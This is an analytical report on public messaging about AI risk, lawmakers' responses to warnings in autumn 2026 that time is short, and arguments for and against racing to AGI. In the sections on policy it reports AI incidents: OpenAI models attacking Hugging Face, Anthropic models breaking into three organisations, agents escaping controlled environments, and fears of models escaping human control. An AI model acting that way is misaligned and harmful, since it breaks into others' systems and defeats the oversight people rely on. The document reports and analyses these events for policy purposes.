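Trippenbach and colleagues work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, covering six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling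 of four randomly selected messages.

Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children were also near the top, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six themes. The authors think that people avoid reminders of death, struggle to imagine a danger unlike anything they have experienced, and underestimate exponential growth. They suggest that underestimating exponential growth makes a scenario such as "AI 2027" feel unrealistic to most readers. The experiment didn't test these explanations, and none of its themes was that time is short.

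Forced choices are good at separating messages that people would otherwise all rate highly, but they give only relative scores. The ranking can't show whether all 18 messages would bring people out to demonstrate or none would. With only three messages per theme, a single bad one can also pull down the theme's average, as happened to mental health with a line about an AI therapist that made a user doubt reality. Three different sentences about extinction might have done better, but that theme did poorly in so many groups that wording is unlikely to explain everything.

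The study also suggests a problem with switching to a message about jobs. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about employment but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is the same gap between concern and policy support that Menon and Zhang found, in a different kind of study and with a message that people liked.

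A real event may persuade people in a way that a forecast can't. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, in late July and in August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. In July, they heard a script arguing that people should take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

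In the August script, the researchers replaced the three executives with the story of how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals. Menon and Zhang's texts relied on unnamed experts, so they were closer to the July script than to the August one.

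But the firm had changed several things at once. The August script also admitted that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, and it replaced a poorly received claim that AI makes people stupid with a more popular one that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have made listeners more receptive to the rest of the script. Engagious doesn't report the scores, the number of participants or the client. It was also testing scripts in favour of safety rules against an opposing script full of claims that it calls weak, and an advocate for faster development would presumably have made a stronger case.

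Participants in the July groups supported six specific measures, including government tests of AI systems and a compulsory off switch, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives accepted specific rules much more readily than "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that any agency would enforce the rules competently. If this holds more widely, campaigners for compulsory testing don't need to convince voters that catastrophe is likely, let alone close. They might still need to convince them of this to get testing put ahead of other issues.

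Long, careful argument has some effect on people who choose to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

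On average, respondents raised their estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but that overstates the shift, because people chose from seven broad ranges and the middle person had moved up by only one. The fifteen people who knew only a little about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most, by an average of 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

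Both authors were on stage, and Soares leads the organisation whose case he was making. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how much the audience was being polite to a speaker who had just spent an hour with them. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have been the least impressed. The question also told respondents to assume that nobody outside the companies would interfere with them, which raises estimates. Most importantly, the audience was unusual. When researchers asked AI specialists a similar question in 2023, the median answer was 5 per cent.

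Even this survey measured only belief and general agreement, not support for a particular law or intention to act. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

### Whether the future crowds out the present

Some critics think that warnings about future AI change what people want, and for the worse. They argue that every headline about extinction draws attention away from harms that AI causes now, such as discrimination, deepfakes and misinformation. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial. A short deadline could make the diversion worse, because a threat three years away draws more attention now than one that would affect people's grandchildren.

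In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the effects of automated decisions, accuses AI companies of doing this deliberately. The tobacco industry defended itself by asking for more research into harms that scientists had already found, whereas AI executives, he argues, point to enormous future harms. This makes present harms look small and the companies look like the only ones able to control their creations. His evidence is that some executives called for a pause in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating a law on AI, and then didn't pause. By September, the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was quoting the one-sentence statement on extinction and, moments later, praising voluntary rules that the companies had designed.

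The order of events fits his account, but it fits others too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and asks whether each alleged effect of talk about extinction occurs, whether that talk caused it, and whether it takes attention away from present harms. For example, such talk is said to bring AI companies more hype and investment, but ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and investment doesn't obviously stop anyone regulating deepfakes. Kayser-Bril notes that official documents from 2016 and 2021 didn't list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. ChatGPT came out between those documents and von der Leyen's speech, so it could explain the change without any strategy. The pause letter also asked for audits and for liability when AI causes harm, which would be odd requests if the aim was to distract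 from present harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on whether reading about existential risk draws people's attention away from the harms AI causes now. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's current harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter.

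The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by less in the third, where the rise was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the large number of comparisons. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen. In every group, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

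One result did point the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of significance after the same allowance. In the third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction. That experiment was larger and each person rated more statements, so its averages are steadier. Its published p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, so a real fall as big as the earlier one is unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi state flatly in their title and text that warnings about extinction don't distract people from immediate harms. When summing up the individual results, they write more carefully that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which fits the mixed numbers better.

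In surveys, people who worry about AI's ethical problems also tend to worry about its dangers. In *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2*, respondents rated several opinions from −3 to +3. Concern about AI's ethical problems averaged 1.4 and the view that AI poses a significant danger averaged 1.2, and people who agreed with one tended to agree with the other. Agreement fell to 1.0 when the survey presented ethical problems as a reason to ignore speculative ones. Much of the public doesn't seem to see the choice between these concerns that the critics and their opponents argue about. The Engagious script that worked best also began with present problems and moved on to future ones.

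Attention, however, is limited in a way that concern isn't. A participant can report high concern about both deepfakes and extinction, but a newspaper has only one front page. If a parliamentary committee can hold ten hearings on AI in a year and six are on loss of control, four remain for everything else, even if its members are equally worried about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, makes a similar distinction. It cites Hoes and Gilardi's work as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

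Kayser-Bril's accusation is about politicians and journalists, so the experiments don't refute it. He also hasn't shown that Europe would have passed stronger rules on discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction. To find out, someone would have to count the hearings, grants and regulators' staff devoted to each kind of harm before and after spring 2023, and compare places where many people heard the warnings with places where hardly anyone did.

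## How have lawmakers responded to warnings that time is short?

In the autumn of 2026, several people who build advanced AI, or who did the research behind it, told politicians that they had about a year to act. Many politicians repeated the warning, and a few proposed drastic laws. But by early December, Congress had passed nothing that restricts AI development, and President Trump still opposed restricting it. Most of the rules companies had to obey came from laws American states and the European Union had adopted before the warnings.

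### The warnings of September to November

Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic in early September was the first of these warnings. By 9 September, Common Dreams' *This Is an Emergency* (2026) had reported criticism of Congress for ignoring insiders like him. The Otago Daily Times' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules* directly linked lawmakers' demands for regulation to Anthropic researchers' warnings of extinction.

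On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that AI improving AI "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one a company can take alone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

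The United Nations took up the subject later that month. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) describes the week from the point of view of the Future of Life Institute, which he heads. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Two days later Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre welcomed this but thought it too vague. He wanted every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable and halt AI that improves itself.

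Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave Congress the shortest deadline. According to Common Dreams, he said it had "maybe a year" to act before it was too late. The outlet quotes only those three words and doesn't explain what he thinks would make it too late after that.

In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that what people did "over the next year" would greatly affect the future. A mathematician at Anthropic had just claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude's help, though nobody had verified the proof. Wang worried more that coming models could automate AI research and then escape human control. He urged the industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang hadn't said that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it.

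Wang's year is also less of a deadline than Hinton's. Wang thinks the coming year matters a great deal, but that doesn't rule out the following year mattering just as much. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, responded to his post by saying that action "can't wait until 2027", which was then only weeks away.

On 24 November Axios reported, after speaking to more than two dozen people, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their most powerful models could not be released safely. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collected the reactions of four senators. Among them, Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the subject off until next year, Mark Kelly of Arizona wanted independent examiners inside the companies immediately, and Bernie Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development.

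On 30 November, AI companies themselves asked for limits. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Amodei called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. He also said that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each new level of capability.

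| Speaker and date | Time stated | Action asked | What followed by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, early September | Danger could rise sharply as soon as 2027 or 2028 | An agreed pace among American companies | Lawmakers demanded new rules within days, but passed none |
| Dario Amodei, 12 September | Self-improvement "is starting to happen" | Outside evaluators, a coordinated pace, global cooperation | Altman matched the promise on evaluators, and Trump rejected guardrails |
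| Altman, Amodei and Delangue at the Security Council, 23 September | No number of years reported | Cooperation, common tests, better disclosure of incidents | A US–China channel for AI incidents and a voluntary American accord, both within a week |
| Geoffrey Hinton, autumn | "Maybe a year" | Action by Congress | Sanders cited him when calling for a pause |
| Alexandr Wang, November | "Over the next year" | A change of course by the industry | Ansari and Sanders called for a pause |
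| Amodei, Altman and Brockman, 30 November | No number of years reported | Legal limits on self-improving AI, and proof of safeguards | Sanders gave a Senate speech on 2 December, but Congress passed no law |

The last column shows only the order of events. For example, Trump and Xi Jinping had planned their talks before the Security Council met, so the incident channel can't be credited to the briefing.

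### What the responses can compel

The most drastic response in Congress is a bill by Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, a court could dissolve a company that broke the law, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

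The pause would begin before the rules were written, which makes the bill better suited to a short deadline than most. Congress would need to agree within a year only on who should decide how to test a model. The pause would last until the new department finished its rules, even if that took three years. This is the bill's main attraction for someone who trusts Hinton's date, but it gives someone who doesn't a reason to fear that a slow bureaucracy could stop an industry needlessly.

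*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence more broadly than the name suggests. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that matches people is closer to AGI than to a machine far beyond the best human minds. Their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprints as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, mentions only AI that exceeds people across most domains. Under the summary's wording, a court might already have to decide whether a current model is illegal. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would also have to decide when gradual improvement across many abilities becomes unacceptable.

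Sen. Bernie Sanders' bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, says that lawmakers had struggled to agree even on much milder rules. It also names OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who endorsed the ban. Bills that haven't passed expire when a Congress ends, and TechRadar reports that Sanders will reintroduce his in January.

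*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a British bill has the same aim. The government's update on AI, published on 7 September, the day before the article, listed no bill on frontier AI. This suggests that ministers don't support the ban, and bills without their support seldom become law. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator, but it can only make recommendations.

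President Trump preferred voluntary commitments to legislation. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the name he now prefers for AI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. Each would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. In June he had signed an executive order that lets developers share models with the government before release. That process is also voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

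Trump rejected the main conclusion of the warnings. In the days after Amodei's essay, he said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president, according to Axios. He told the UN General Assembly that he opposed any international scheme to govern AI, and on the day of the accord he promised never to "stifle" the technology. He did agree with Xi on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, but neither step requires anyone to slow down.

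Of the autumn's responses, only California's clearly had legal force. In mid-September Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, the Los Angeles Times reports. He didn't need new legislation because California's lawmakers had already passed the law. Officials who want to act within months usually need an existing law like this to build on.

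### The new Congress

The elections of 3 November 2026 changed what Congress can do. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. This is the best evidence so far that the issue of AI can decide how people vote, since earlier polls mostly measured concern. But the question combined AI with data centres, so the result doesn't separate voters angry about electricity bills from those afraid of extinction.

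The party's plans are just as mixed. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, named protection from rising energy costs as a priority, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report. Others want independent tests of advanced models and clearer rules on when companies are liable for harm. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts is also rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new ones. Of the measures Democrats have described, this comes closest to addressing Amodei and Wang's worries. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author hasn't yet accepted the changes.

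Trump can veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Before a bill even reaches Trump, it usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Ed Mills, an analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could instead add AI rules to the bills that Congress must pass every year. Trump would then have to reject, say, the defence budget to reject the AI rules.

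Committees can act without the president. From January, their Democratic leaders can compel executives to testify under oath, as Casar wants. Hearings can establish what companies know about their own models, though they can't slow a training run. In October, several leading House Democrats had to ask the companies for such information because they didn't yet have the power to demand it.

### The law's calendar

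Few binding rules will start within the year that Hinton described.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect |
| January 2027 | The new Congress meets |
| About November 2027 | The year that Wang described ends, and roughly the one that Hinton gave Congress |
| 2 December 2027 | The first group of postponed EU duties for high-risk AI begins |
| During 2028 | Illinois begins to require audits |
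| Mid-2028 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers |
| 2 August 2028 | The second group of postponed EU duties begins |
| January 2029 | The next American president takes office |

New York's law is the only new rule in the table that takes effect before Hinton's year ends. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Illinois's audits could reveal more because outsiders would check whether companies follow their plans, but the audits will start too late if Hinton is right.

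The European delay is weak evidence that lawmakers failed to respond, even though it looks like the clearest example. The postponement took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review, so it can't be a reaction to warnings that came in September. The delayed duties also mostly concern AI in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices, and wouldn't stop a company from automating its own research. Separate EU rules for the most powerful general models have applied since August 2025, and EU officials have been able to enforce them since August 2026.

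Trump's term causes a bigger mismatch. If Congress has until November 2027, any federal law will need his signature or enough votes to override his veto. If Kokotajlo's median is right, companies could automate programming about six months before the next president takes office. Waiting for a different president makes sense only for people who expect to still have time in 2029 or later. For everyone else, persuading Republicans is more useful than appealing to Democrats who already agree.

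Companies can delay their own work sooner than lawmakers can act, but these delays are short. Anthropic's six-week delay is about a ninth of the year that Hinton allows. If a competitor keeps working during that time, the world gains less than six weeks, and Anthropic may lose some of its lead.

### Warnings or incidents

The attack on Hugging Face came in July, before any of the autumn warnings. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations. Politicians who demanded action in September may have been reacting to those events.

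Many lawmakers said they were responding to AI incidents. Sanders's office gave the incidents as the reason for his bill, according to MeriTalk. Earlier in September, ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight, citing AI agents that escaped from controlled environments. The UN's scientific panel also referred to the attack on Hugging Face, and House Democrats asked companies in an October letter to list cases in which AI had done things its designers didn't intend. None of these responses depends on a forecast of when AGI will arrive, since someone who thinks it is fifty years away can still want to know why a company's model broke into another company.

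Accounts differ on the date of Sanders's bill. MeriTalk says he introduced it on 3 September, before Coxon's resignation became news and nine days before Amodei's essay. The Associated Press reports that he and Casar unveiled it on 23 September, after both. The autumn warnings couldn't have prompted the bill if the earlier date is right, and the later date would be only weak evidence that they did, because staff need time to draft a bill that creates a federal department.

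Lawmakers were already proposing AI legislation before July. On 8 June, PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) described a wave of proposals and attributed it to pressure from voters worried about their communities. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed compulsory tests for loss of control in 2025. So some of the autumn's activity would have happened without the incidents or the warnings.

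The warnings had a clearer effect on what politicians said. Kelly's statement of 25 November began with the people inside AI companies who were "sounding the alarm", and Ansari asked how many more of them would have to warn Congress. Neither mentioned July. Sanders had already been calling for a ban since September, so the new warnings gave him another argument for it. The Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that in his Senate speech of 2 December he cited Hinton, Amodei and Elon Musk alongside cyberattacks, polls and local votes against data centres.

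The two causes, warnings and incidents, may also depend on each other. Coxon cited the attack on Hugging Face when he resigned, so the incidents helped shape at least one warning. Warnings could also make an incident more persuasive. A senator who has never heard of loss of control may see the attack as an ordinary security failure, while one who heard a forecast of it in the spring may see a prediction come true. If so, the response can't be meaningfully divided between the two causes, because neither would have done much alone.

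Better evidence could help show whether lawmakers were responding to the Hugging Face incident in July or to the warnings. Researchers could count bills, speeches and requests for hearings in each week of 2026 to see whether activity rose in late July or only in September. They could also compare what lawmakers wrote into successive drafts. A new duty to report incidents is probably a response to the July incident, whereas an immediate pause or an audit of self-improving AI fits the warnings better. Comparing parliaments could also help, because people everywhere could read about the incident, but campaigners briefed legislators in some countries far more than in others.

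An experiment would be more convincing. A campaign group could offer briefings about short timelines to a randomly chosen half of the House, then count how many members in each half sponsor a bill. With about 217 members in each half, if 10 per cent of the unbriefed half sponsored the bill, the study would usually detect a rise to about 20 per cent in the briefed half. It would usually miss a rise to 13 per cent, although those six or seven extra sponsors might matter a good deal in a close vote. Members who attended would also talk to colleagues who hadn't, which would make the effect of the briefings look smaller than it was.

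### Why an official may do nothing

Officials who are told that only a few years remain to make AI go well hear similar warnings about other subjects every week. Seifert wrote *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency* after someone advised him to tell diplomats that humanity could be over in two or three years. He thinks this warning would usually fail. Thousands of scientists already bring officials detailed forecasts of catastrophe, each with two to four years left to prevent it, and the big problems all look about equally serious and complex to a busy official.

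Seifert says officials take their priorities from a few close confidants or a team of perhaps 15 to 50 people. A team that changed its plans whenever an outsider raised an alarm wouldn't last long, so the people who rise to the top tend to be good at resisting alarms. They may listen politely to a forecast endorsed by Nobel laureates without changing anything. He thinks most institutions change course only after a severe shock, which would help explain why the July incidents seem to have influenced Congress more than years of open letters did.

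He advises people to spend less effort on conveying urgency and more on being useful. An official can rarely do anything about "an international treaty" this week, but may need help with a draft her minister must approve by Friday. A congressional aide rewriting the FRONTIER Act, for instance, probably needs a workable definition of self-improving AI more than another essay about the deadline. The weakness of this advice is that trust takes time to build. If Hinton is right about the year, an adviser who takes 18 months to earn an official's trust will have it six months too late.

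In the summer of 2026, the director of a think tank that briefs European and UN officials argued that the world already has plenty of good proposals but lacks political will. The director roughly estimated that at least a third of the officials they had met at international forums had never had a serious conversation about advanced AI escaping control. Of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI, about 7 per cent raised something like loss of control, and fewer than 1 per cent mentioned extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Officials who think the danger is decades away will leave it to their successors.

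The director admits to having a stake in this, since it implies that donors should give more to similar think tanks. The third is also an impression from meetings, not a survey. But the director's experience exposes a gap in Seifert's argument about shocks. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking abilities, ministers' advisers in Europe became more interested in cybersecurity but not in other AI risks. Some asked whether it was all hype. A shock may therefore change policy only on the risk that officials already recognise.

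The same director counted 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023, and estimated that the number doubles about every five and a half months. At that rate, a majority of the 535 members would have done so by the autumn of 2027, around the end of Hinton's year. But if the handful was five, the number has doubled only three times in more than three years, or about once every 13 months, and it would not reach a majority until mid-2029. Talking about a danger is also much easier than voting to restrict an industry, and by the director's count only about three members had gone much further than talking.

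Surveys of officials are scarce. The best one, reported in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), covered 524 elected county, city and township officials in the United States in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent. Yet 57 per cent thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52 per cent felt too poorly informed to make them.

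These officials were worried and wanted rules, which fits Seifert's view that a shortage of concern isn't the main problem. They also didn't expect to have to act soon, which fits the director's view. Many may have thought that regulating AI was the federal government's job, and township councillors who thought so were probably right. The study can't show what changed the officials' minds, because ChatGPT and the first open letter calling for a pause both came out between the two surveys. The effects of the 2026 incidents and warnings are hard to separate for the same reason, since they came within weeks of each other.

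Campaigners report a few successes from briefing lawmakers directly. ControlAI, a group that wants governments to ban superintelligence, had one employee working on Canada's parliament. According to the think-tank director, that employee brought together members of several parties who signed the group's statement, and parliament then held hearings on superintelligence. The case shows that politicians will sometimes take up the subject before a disaster in their own country forces them to, but the account comes from an ally and covers only one country, so it can't show how often briefings fail.

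In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), the head of ControlAI, urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Dozens of legislators in Washington have repeated the warning. The remaining obstacle is that the president and most of his party haven't accepted the demands that come with it.

Even Democrats who agree that time is short haven't settled who in Congress should do the work. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland had backed a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December Senate Democrats chose Schumer over him as leader, and Schumer hasn't said whether he supports the idea. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel because it would take work away from their own committees. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety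 and innovation. They plan to help write bills, assess the causes of each new AI incident, and advise Congress on how to respond.

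## How is the shortage of time used to argue for going faster?

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, both former OpenAI employees, have described futures in which AGI arrives around 2027. Kokotajlo worries most about people losing control of AI, and his team later called for international limits on building superintelligence. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build it first because he worries most about China getting there before America.

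Suppose an official thinks that racing would raise the chance of losing control of AI from 5 to 10 per cent, and cut the chance that a hostile government gets superintelligence first from 30 to 10 per cent. Racing then adds five percentage points to the first risk and takes 20 off the second. She should race only if she thinks the second outcome would be more than a quarter as bad as the first. Having less time makes both dangers more pressing, but it doesn't help her decide which is worse.

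### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner made his case in "Situational Awareness", a book-length essay published in June 2024. He expects AGI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows about a year later, according to a forum post, *Summary of Situational Awareness*. Superintelligence would then speed up every other science, including weapons design. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list him among the analysts who fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. A country that could do either would no longer have to fear nuclear retaliation.

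He also thinks the United States could lose. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness", he writes that "China isn't at all out of the game yet". A trained model is a file of numbers, so a spy who copied it would steal years of American work at once. He therefore wants AI companies to have far better security. He fears that if China won, its government could make totalitarian rule permanent, because with superintelligent police and propagandists it might never face a successful revolt.

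The most persuasive part of the argument is about safety. Aschenbrenner says that a "healthy lead" would give America a margin of error in the dangerous period when superintelligence emerges, because it could use part of the lead to make the technology safe. If the leading Chinese models are about seven months behind, as the AI Futures Project estimates, American companies could stop for six months and still be ahead. With a two-week lead, they could hardly stop at all. Aschenbrenner also thinks that only a country with a healthy lead could persuade others to accept a treaty against the spread of superintelligence. Someone who fears losing control of AI most could therefore want to race now so that they can slow down later.

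*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects this conclusion but gives two more arguments for it. The first is that AI could bring great benefits, such as cures for diseases, and going faster would bring them sooner. The second is that AI safety research may need more advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants. If so, slowing AI down would also slow safety research, and the extra time would be worth less than it seems.

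The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes a different case for speed. Its preamble quotes the president calling technological dominance "a national security imperative", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan*. Its introduction, reprinted on Ernest Chiang's website, describes the race as "America's to win". Under the plan, federal agencies are to find and repeal rules that hold AI back.

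But this case doesn't depend on AGI being near. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissing the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. On this view, the best argument for hurrying is commercial. Once a foreign government has built its hospitals and tax offices around one country's chips and software, it will find switching expensive, so early sales bring lasting influence, and any rule that delays a product may reduce those sales. An official can accept all of this while thinking AGI is fifty years away, and the main replies to Aschenbrenner won't change his mind.

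### The replies

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. They give each outcome a score and then lower two of the scores. The table shows the scores for one country. Only their order matters, since nobody has measured them.

| What happens | On the argument for racing | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting the decisive advantage |
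|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They lower the score for a shared race from 2 to 1 because they think racing makes several catastrophes more likely. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Much of their work is also testing whether models are dangerous, which achieves little if competition keeps a company from stopping when they are. So even if safety research needs advanced models, a race could make that research less useful.

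Racing would also leave less time for work that depends on people agreeing, such as passing laws and negotiating treaties, which faster progress in machine learning doesn't speed up. Laws and treaties are needed because even a perfectly obedient AI could help a dictator, and a rival government could start a war because it fears falling too far behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence by making hidden missiles easier to find and by leaving leaders less time to decide whether an attack is real.

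The score for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. If AI advanced through thirty levels, a country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The country behind could also steal the leader's model, sabotage its data centres or, in the extreme case, fire missiles at them. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, in which only the top level would reliably stop the most determined state spies. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is a serious threat and wants better security for that reason. If he got it, this part of the reply would be much weaker.

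An intelligence explosion might produce a long enough lead very quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that it would also make people more likely to lose control of their AI, and that a government without control of its AI has no advantage over anyone.

The last column of the table supports their conclusion less well than they suggest. They say racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it still never does worse than holding back. Both choices score 3 if the rival holds back, and racing scores 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. On these scores, a government that couldn't influence its rival should still race.

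Their case therefore also depends on the claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose the scores can be treated as real quantities, and there is a 40 per cent chance that China races if America holds back. Holding back is then worth 1.8 to America on average. Racing is worth less than that only if it raises the chance of China racing above 60 per cent. Whether American policy has that much influence in Beijing is a political question that can't be settled from the table.

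They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but they mention that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. In that case, the score for a shared race could fall below zero, and a country should hold back even if its rival didn't.

They also think a government can make its rival less likely to race. They prefer agreements that each side can check, with sanctions for breaking them, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated substantially during the Cold War. They are less sure about deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage the other's most advanced AI projects. It could buy time, but if those projects became too secure to hack, the only threat left would be a missile strike, and a government might attack a data centre because it guessed wrongly about what was inside.

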